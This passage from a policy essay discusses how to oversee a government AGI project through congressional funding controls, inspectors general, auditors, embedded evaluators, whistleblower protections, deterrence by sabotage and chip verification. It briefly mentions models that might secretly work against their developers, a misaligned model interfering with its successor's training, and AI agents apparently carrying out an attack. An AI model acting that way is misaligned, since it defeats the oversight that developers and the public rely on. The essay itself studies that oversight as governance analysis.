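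Control over funding would be the committee's strongest power. Congress cannot give a committee a veto over how the executive carries out a law, because the Supreme Court rejected such vetoes in 1983. But it can pass a law withholding funds until officials deliver specified documents. In the defence bill for 2026, it withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. An AI law could withhold part of the project's computing budget until the committee received each model's test results.

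This works only if members are willing to let the project slow down, and a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate. The minority should therefore have some oversight rights of its own. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from an agency, but courts have not settled whether those members can enforce it. A founding statute could explicitly let a minority sue for documents or order an audit.

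### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can see their department's records and subpoena documents from contractors, and they report to Congress twice a year. They cannot order the department to stop what it is doing. The defence secretary can block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons.

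On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could dismiss them again after giving notice. The following month, the White House budget office held back money from the council that trains and coordinates inspectors general.

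An AI project's inspector general would have the same weakness, unless the courts let Congress protect officials who only investigate and report. The statute could also make dismissal less useful by requiring the inspector general to send working papers to the congressional committee every month, so that a successor could not bury an unfinished investigation.

A national project would probably involve the Department of Energy, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and several companies. If each department's inspector general saw only that department's share, nobody might notice that one department was paying for computing time used by another's secret programme. Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general to follow a single programme across departments. The one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan worked from 2008 until January 2026 and reported to Congress every quarter. A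 special inspector general for an AI project would need staff who can read training records as well as accounts.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, which makes the GAO more independent than an inspector general. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so Congress could not give the comptroller general the power to stop a training run.

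The GAO also has trouble getting information that the White House wants to withhold. It can sue an agency for records, but the administration can block suits for records of intelligence activities, and in 2002 a court dismissed the GAO's case against Vice President Dick Cheney over his energy task force. Forethought recommends expanding the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. More staff would not help if they could not enter the project's sites, so the founding statute would have to give the GAO's cleared auditors an explicit right to do so.

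The Government Accountability Office is not fully independent. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half, although Congress did not adopt the cut. The comptroller general's term ended that December, and an acting head took over. The president nominates the permanent successor, and congressional leaders can only recommend names.

Forethought points out that AI systems automatically create records, often including their reasoning, which other AI systems can search. This may make auditing easier. But an auditor who checked a random 3,000 of 10 million sessions and found nothing wrong could still have missed nearly 10,000 improper ones, and a plot might need only a few. Auditors should therefore examine every session in the riskiest categories, such as requests from senior officials to change a model's training.

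### The White House Accord

Private evaluators have gained a larger role since September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to placing independent evaluators inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks:

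- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three

The board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and must make sure the company corrects any problems. Formally, it has both the information and the power to act, but its members are the company's own directors, and the Accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also names no common auditor and sets no standard way of testing. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

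The Accord's most useful idea for a government project is that auditors report to someone other than the managers they audit. An equivalent public committee would need members the project's director could not choose, and a duty to tell Congress when the project failed to correct a problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also interfere with the training of its successor before outsiders saw it.

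Anthropic acted first, in October, by giving six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to those removals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

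These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research is testing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

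| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion by models |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague on the risk team would | Freely with approved staff, but OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No company veto, with redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
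| What staff say | Covered by the general rules | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The rule on confirmation could silence an employee whose account OpenAI disputes and no document supports. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something is missing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to thezvi, the agreements may satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

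### A public disagreement with Anthropic

METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November that show what deep access can produce, although the work began before the embedding programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

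METR, an outside group, had publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own alarm, but it could not make Anthropic act. Readers also could not check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR responded with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

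Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. A government could make the same argument about foreign rivals, and it would also have the power to classify the evidence and prosecute anyone who revealed it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

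Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, and the company thinks they should hold no shares in the developer. Yet the first partner it named was Accenture, a consultancy that already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should assess it.

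Anthropic compares its programme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that American national banks pay fees to their regulator, which decides whom to send. An AI project could similarly pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the congressional committee or the GAO could choose the evaluators. The project could object to an evaluator as a security risk, but not because of their earlier findings.

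Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions. A founding statute could bar the safety board from voting on a model until it had answered the evaluators' objections in writing. This would not give private organisations a veto, but it would create a record if a board member ignored a warning.

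### Dissent within the project

Staff need a way to challenge decisions when the problem is too slow or complicated for an emergency halt. An engineer might think, for instance, that a key test measures the wrong ability. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that requires each concern to be resolved, not just recorded. A surrogate could present the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous.

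The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a similar process since 1980. An employee who disagrees with a decision submits a written "differing professional opinion", in person or through a surrogate. The agency appoints a panel of three people who did not work on the decision, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel advises a senior manager, who decides the case. The employee may appeal to a higher official.

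In 2013 Michael Peck, the agency's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, filed such an opinion. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the reactors no longer met the terms of their licence. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after he filed. The reactors kept running in the meantime. Peck may have been wrong, but a review this slow could be a problem for an AI project, whose effective compute could increase roughly 20-fold in 14 months at past rates of growth.

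An AI project would need a much faster version. A panel could decide within three days whether to pause the disputed step and give a full answer within two weeks. If 2,000 technical staff each filed one opinion every ten years, the project would receive 200 a year. If each opinion took three panellists two weeks, the reviews would occupy about 26 people full time, or a little over 1% of the technical staff. Appeals should go to the safety board, since managers would otherwise have the final word on criticism of their own decisions.

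Anonymity is harder to keep in a project divided into small compartments. If only four people saw a test result, a surrogate who raises a complaint about it cannot conceal for long which of them it came from. The dissenter then depends on protection from punishment.

### Whistleblower law

Staff whose managers ignore a warning may want to take it outside the project. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees but excludes the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules. Another law, first passed as part of the defence bill for 2013, protects federal contractors' employees when they report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general, the GAO or certain other officials, but not when they go to a journalist. It also excludes most contract work for intelligence agencies, so these employees could lose their protection if the government moved the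 project to such an agency.

A contractor's employee who has seen no illegal act or gross mismanagement will usually have to rely on the clause about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. When judges apply similar wording in federal employees' cases, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and what kind it would be. An engineer might think that a change in monitoring has raised the chance of losing control of the next model from 1% to 3%, but be unable to say how or when this would happen. A judge might call that danger speculative, even though it could be the most important fact in the project.

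Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The law already protects contractors' employees who report what they reasonably believe is a specific danger. Her wording would also protect them if they reported a higher probability of catastrophe without identifying a specific danger. Read broadly, it could even protect someone who published the project's security plans in the hope of stopping the project. The law could avoid this by covering only disclosures to cleared recipients, such as the inspector general and the congressional committee.

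Employees must be able to reach those recipients directly. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump from Congress for about three weeks past the legal deadline, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security to be able to speak to Congress themselves. The project could give each employee the names of two or three cleared committee staff and a secure way to contact them.

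Laws written for AI close only part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security weaknesses that could allow the theft of advanced AI, but it keeps the requirement that other dangers be "substantial and specific". California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and makes large developers provide an anonymous reporting channel. But it also requires the danger to be "specific and substantial", and a state has little authority over a federal project. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

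Even in a company, it can be unclear what staff may tell outside evaluators, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A state project could prevent some of these disputes by listing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal that follows such contact.

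Employees can also act together. Forethought notes that Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. They organised after the bomb was finished, when they could speak more freely. AI researchers have more bargaining power while the project still needs them.

### Immunity from national courts

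An international project would lose some of these checks, because treaties usually give international organisations immunity from national courts. This immunity is useful because, without it, a judge in the country hosting an AGI project might order the staff to hand over the weights. But it also prevents injured people, dismissed employees and prosecutors from using those courts to make the project disclose facts.

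UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. A UN convention requires the organisation to provide some way of settling private claims, but the UN rejected the victims' claims without a hearing. When the victims sued, the UN relied on its immunity and American courts dismissed the case. The UN apologised in 2016 and promised help worth $400 million, but member states paid only a small part of it. An AI treaty should therefore set up a claims body and its funding before anything goes wrong.

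| What immunity blocks | Possible replacement | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by employees | An independent staff tribunal | The International Labour Organization's tribunal hears cases from CERN and ITER staff |
| Claims for damage | Binding arbitration, with money set aside | Many organisations accept arbitration in their commercial contracts |
| Prosecution of officials | A duty to lift immunity for serious crimes | Organisations can already choose to lift it |
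| Inquiries by one country's legislature | A joint committee of members' parliaments | National and European parliamentarians jointly scrutinise the police agency Europol |
| Audits by one country's auditors | Auditors drawn from members' national audit offices | CERN's external auditors |

The decision to lift immunity needs care because an organisation's director often makes it. A director who had given the model a secret loyalty would be deciding whether they themselves could be prosecuted. In a nine-member project, any three founding members could refer the case to an independent judge, and the suspect's own country would have no vote.

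A staff tribunal is also slow, and a whistleblower who loses a job may wait years for its judgement. The treaty could let the tribunal suspend a dismissal immediately. It could also require every founding member to protect employees who report to the joint parliamentary committee. Otherwise an employee's home government might prosecute the disclosure under its own secrecy laws.

### What the project could publish

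Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers should publish the evidence about risk as well as an evaluator's verdict. The study of how people could lose control of AI is so new that auditors have no agreed standard for measuring the danger, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. McCandlish's concern about helping rivals is still reasonable, and a state project could not publish everything Cotra wants.

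An AI project could publish much more about its oversight than about its models. American intelligence agencies already release their total budget and yearly statistics on some kinds of surveillance. The project's annual report might state that the safety board considered 40 steps and refused three, that staff filed 60 dissents of which panels upheld six, and that managers rejected four of the auditors' 90 requests for documents. None of these figures would help anyone build a model. If the number of dissents fell from 60 to five the year after a prominent dismissal, legislators would have a reason to ask whether staff had become afraid to object.

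Managers could make complaint figures look better by persuading people to withdraw complaints, so the inspector general should compile the figures. The report could also state whether each major conclusion about safety depended on secret evidence, as METR does, and name the outside body that had seen that evidence.

The project could release its training records after three years unless a panel that included outsiders voted to keep them secret. Anything that would help someone make a weapon would stay secret permanently. If methods keep improving at their past rate, a developer using three-year-old methods would need about 23 times as much compute as the leader to match its results. Most of the records would then be of little use to a close rival, though they could still help a weaker group.

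## Dealing with states outside the project

Legislators, auditors and member governments with access to a project can check it, but a foreign state usually has no vote or inspectors in it and may learn of a breakthrough too late to respond. As Katzke and Futerman argue, a state that expects the project to dominate it may steal the research or attack the data centres. It may also rush to build a rival. Each response would endanger the members too, so they have both selfish and moral reasons to reassure outsiders.

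### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that the threat of sabotage makes each power hold back, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

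A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run through hacking or a recruited employee. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply and finally bomb the data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse also tells planners to prepare for espionage and cyberattacks before any open threat of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a standoff of this kind already exists and want to make it more stable. Under their proposal, governments would state how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

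Critics doubt that a rival could recognise the danger in time. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, but a dangerous training run looks much like a commercial one. Suppose a country starts 40 large runs a year and one is dangerous. Suppose also that a rival's spies recognise a dangerous run 90% of the time but mistake 5% of harmless runs for dangerous ones. Fewer than a third of the runs they flagged would be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged run would usually hit a harmless one. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance.

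Sabotage may not delay a project for long either. Staff can keep backup copies of the weights and move the work to another site. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. Bombing would do more damage, but a strike on another nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Leaders might therefore dismiss the threat of a strike as a bluff.

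Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that the threat doesn't have to be certain. A government that saw a 30% chance of losing a $1 trillion project would have a good reason to negotiate. But it would also have a reason to bury its data centres and conceal its progress, which would make rivals more nervous. The idea is more useful as a warning about how outsiders may react than as a substitute for an agreement with them.

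### What Intelsat for AGI offers outsiders

MacAskill's plan for Forethought rewards countries that stay out of the race, even if they never join the project. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to exceed the 10^27 FLOP training limit without permission, and has not used cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It then receives:

- a share of the project's profits
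- cheap, restricted access to the models that the project makes available
- the right to trade in products that AI develops
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a fair share of any resources that become newly valuable

Other countries receive none of this and lose all AI-related trade. The plan gives only members the right to buy frontier chips, so even a non-member in good standing would have to join to be sure of getting them. This is a strong reason to join, but it makes good standing less attractive to a country such as China that wants to build its own AI industry.

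The conditions need tighter wording. Large states routinely hack each other, so a strict reading of "cyber attacks" could exclude China on the first day. A country might lose its standing because one of its companies exceeded the limit before the treaty existed. The treaty should set a start date and list which attacks count. The United States could also block any decision on a country's standing, and the draft does not specify a country's status while members disagree.

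The profits come from the reserved 10% of equity. Half of that equity is shared equally between countries and half in proportion to population. The table shows the result for two invented countries, assuming that 190 countries with a combined 8 billion people qualify and the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year.

| | Arvenia | Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 million | 200 million |
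| Share from the equal half | 0.026% | 0.026% |
| Share from the population half | 0.0025% | 0.125% |
| Total share | 0.029% | 0.151% |
| Yearly income | $288 million | $1.5 billion |
| Income per person | $72 | $7.60 |

Belmora has 50 times as many people as Arvenia but receives only about five times as much money. The formula is a cheap way to win the support of many small governments, but it does much less to restrain a potential rival. China would receive about $9 billion a year, less than 0.1% of its economy, so it would care far more about chips, trade and its own security.

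The threat of exclusion is stronger, but it could backfire. Once AI helps to design most goods, a ban on AI-related trade is nearly a full embargo, and a country under embargo has little to lose by racing to develop AI. Members could instead withdraw benefits in stages and tell the country how to regain them.

American chip controls are a small-scale test of exclusion. The latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). But Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Beijing has also proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools. Exclusion can slow a large state for a while, but it gives that state a reason to build a supply chain that the project cannot cut off.

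### Promises after the project has won

States outside the project would have to give up racing now in return for benefits that mostly come later. Once the project had a decisive lead, its members could cancel those benefits, and the outsiders might have no way to respond. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

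The project's promises would be least convincing to the states that matter most, those with a good chance of winning the race themselves. As a rough calculation, suppose winning is worth 1 to a state, being dominated is worth 0 and the promised benefits are worth 0.5. A weak state with a 10% chance of winning should accept the offer if it sees more than a 20% chance that members will keep their word. A close rival with a 40% chance of winning would need to be more than 80% sure. Fear of an AI catastrophe would lower both thresholds, but the close rival's would still be higher.

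Members could make the offer more credible by delivering some benefits early, in forms they cannot take back. For example, they could help outsiders fix flaws in their power grids and hospital networks, or sell them enough chips to run their own capable models. The model specification could forbid attacks on any country's sovereignty, and foreign inspectors could check that the project was using the approved model. Members could still change the specification later, but they would need several governments' consent if the treaty included the founders' requirement.

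Because the United States could block enforcement against itself, outsiders should be able to take broken promises to an independent arbitrator, with money already set aside for compensation. But an arbitrator couldn't stop an invasion, so China and Russia would probably rely on their nuclear weapons as the real guarantee. They would need far more trust to accept an agreement that required them to disarm first.

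### What inspectors could check

Members would want to know that both outsiders and other members were keeping to the training limit. They would also have to check that any larger run they had approved was not training a model to automate AI research. Rivals would have different questions, such as whether the project had really paused, how large its next run would be and what instructions its models had.

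Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a forbidden computation from a permitted one. They would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it can show or prevent | Main gap | State in late 2026 |
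|---|---|---|---|
| Power and satellite monitoring | Where large sites are and how hard they are working | What the chips are computing | Usable for large sites |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled and home-made chips | In use but incomplete |
| Visits to data centres | The number of chips, their wiring and the logs | Hidden sites, and false logs | Possible, but with no agreed procedure |
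| Offline licensing | Stops a chip that lacks a current licence | Older chips and tampering | Years from wide use |
| "Fixed set" limits | Prevent chips from joining a large cluster | Training spread over slow connections | Years from wide use |
| Flexible chip controls | Could refuse computations that break agreed rules | Unproven security | Early research |

The last three methods build rules into the chips themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found such mechanisms possible in principle but likely to take several years to develop and deploy. Another group estimated that a convincing prototype of the flexible version would take about 18 months of concentrated work. Chips already in data centres would still lack these features once they were developed.

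A state could break the limit with a fairly small share of the world's chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 48 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. Grid monitors might notice a new site using that much power, but a large aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so a data centre inside one would be hard to spot.

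Inspectors would have to account for almost every advanced chip, which nobody can do today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, A News reported. The United States could not create a complete system alone, because Chinese manufacturers would also have to build the same controls into their chips.

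Inspections also carry a security risk, since a visitor who learns the layout of a data centre can help plan an attack on it. To reduce this risk, inspectors could use sealed equipment that both sides have examined, and report only whether a site has kept to the rules.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a similar problem while they were still enemies. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected Soviet violations and the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred to put a cable in the ground near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets wanted to measure the seismic waves from a distance.

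In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and their 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests took effect that December. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the joint measurements as evidence that rivals can develop verification methods together while competing to build the technology.

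In an AI version, each side could first do a training run of an agreed size while the other used power readings and chip counts to estimate how much computing it took. Each side could then try to hide a second run at a test site. Both would learn how easy it was to cheat, and neither would have to share weights or training methods. The comparison has limits, because a training run doesn't produce anything like the signal a nuclear explosion sends through the ground, which scientists can detect from far away.

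Hastings-Woodhouse would place this work in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, perhaps Sandia, which already studies remote sensing and verification. Keeping it outside the core project would allow less strict clearances for staff and let foreign scientists join. The government could also pay Nvidia to work on the chips.

Work on monitoring can begin before a treaty takes effect. The organisation set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has built more than 300 stations, even though the treaty has never entered into force.

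### Intelligence on rivals

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not produce one in time for the war, but the Allies found strong evidence of this only in late 1944, in documents captured in Strasbourg. By then Groves oversaw both the building of the American bomb and the gathering of intelligence on foreign atomic work. The project continued at full speed, though the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning that Germany no longer had a serious bomb programme.

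A separate intelligence office might not have found the truth any sooner. But its staff would have had less reason to play down evidence that the race was over, and could have asked the president whether the project should change course. A project can also underestimate its rivals. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four.

Hastings-Woodhouse fears that an AI project could repeat with China the mistake made about Germany. She points to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. She proposes a division to track rivals, which would estimate China's progress from electricity use, chip smuggling and the work of its leading researchers.

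She suggests putting this division in the Defense Department, but the department might have its own reasons to exaggerate a threat. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. Satellite photographs later showed only a few long-range missile launchers. An office under the director of national intelligence would be more separate from the people building the AI, but the present director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force. If the Force ever took charge of a project, he would be leading the project while also assessing the rival used to justify it.

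Wherever the office sits, analysts should give a range of dates for a rival's next advance, record their forecasts and report their errors to the safety board, so that the board can see whether they consistently overestimate the rival. Diplomacy can supply evidence too. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials say safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

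### Plans for four crises

Leaders may have only hours to respond to a crisis, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans as detailed as those the United States kept for nuclear war. The plans should specify who decides, who contacts the other government and what each side may offer.

**The project pauses.** If the safety board halts training because of a catastrophic risk, the United States would tell China and open talks on a non-proliferation treaty, ideally sharing evidence of the dangerous capability. Chinese officials might suspect a trick or see a chance to catch up. Their scientists could check the claim by watching the model misbehave on isolated computers, without learning how the project trained it. Staff should prepare these demonstrations in advance, because observers could learn a new hacking technique by seeing it used.

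If a rival made a breakthrough, the project's leaders would be under great pressure to skip their own safety checks. The plan should first require an independent assessment of the evidence, perhaps within 48 hours. It should then list responses that don't involve a riskier training run, such as protecting the power grid, moving the model weights to safer sites and proposing talks. If the leaders still want to accept more risk, they should have to ask the legislature instead of quietly lowering the standard.

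If someone steals the model's weights, the project cannot get them back, because the thief can copy them. Security staff would close the route the thief used and work out how many chips the thief needs to run the model. Another team could use the project's own copy to find the software flaws the stolen one is likely to exploit, then help companies fix them. Diplomats would contact the government holding the model and might offer help with safeguards, since a badly controlled copy would endanger both countries.

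**A rival threatens force.** Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a nuclear-armed state might threaten strikes if it believed the project was close to a decisive advantage. The project could offer a short pause and an inspection if its members had already agreed who could authorise them. Responding is harder for a coalition because, with half the computers outside the United States, a partner could be attacked over a training run it had voted against. Host countries should therefore have a say in the response, and members should agree beforehand whether an attack on one site counts as an attack on all members.

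### A convention with a one-month pause

Another of MacAskill's proposals for Forethought would involve outside countries in decisions before any project had won. It aims to govern an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves very rapidly by doing AI research. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties on the problems this rapid progress would create. Forethought thinks this might be feasible if governments could agree quickly enough, but is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

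One month is very short. In 1945 delegates from 50 countries took two months in San Francisco to complete the UN Charter, working from a draft the major powers had prepared the year before. Governments would need to have draft AI treaties ready before the pause, leaving only the main disputes for the meeting.

A later pause would also let a rival that kept working gain more ground. At past rates of growth, the rival would increase its effective compute by about a quarter in a month. If AI had made its research ten times as fast, the increase could be eightfold or more. The threshold should therefore come before AI does most of the research, even though fewer leaders would then believe a convention was necessary.

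The proposal also needs a rule in case the month ends without a treaty. An automatic restart would let the United States wait out the talks, while an indefinite pause would let any rival delay the United States by refusing to sign. The convention could allow development to resume in small steps under outside inspection while the talks continue.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI's risks but have not agreed on limits or inspections. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow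 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised another exchange by or in November.

The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

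The rules of a useful channel would let American officials report an unexplained incident before anyone had established who was responsible. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could not have explained the attack during that week, because they wouldn't have known its source.

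In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

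The main result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers more kinds of force than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more general, with Xi calling for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

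Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Monitoring it would be difficult, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting expected only modest progress, such as exchanging information about recent incidents. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue there. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even without settling their dispute over chips, they could make the incident channel useful by naming the officials who will answer it and the incidents they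 must report.
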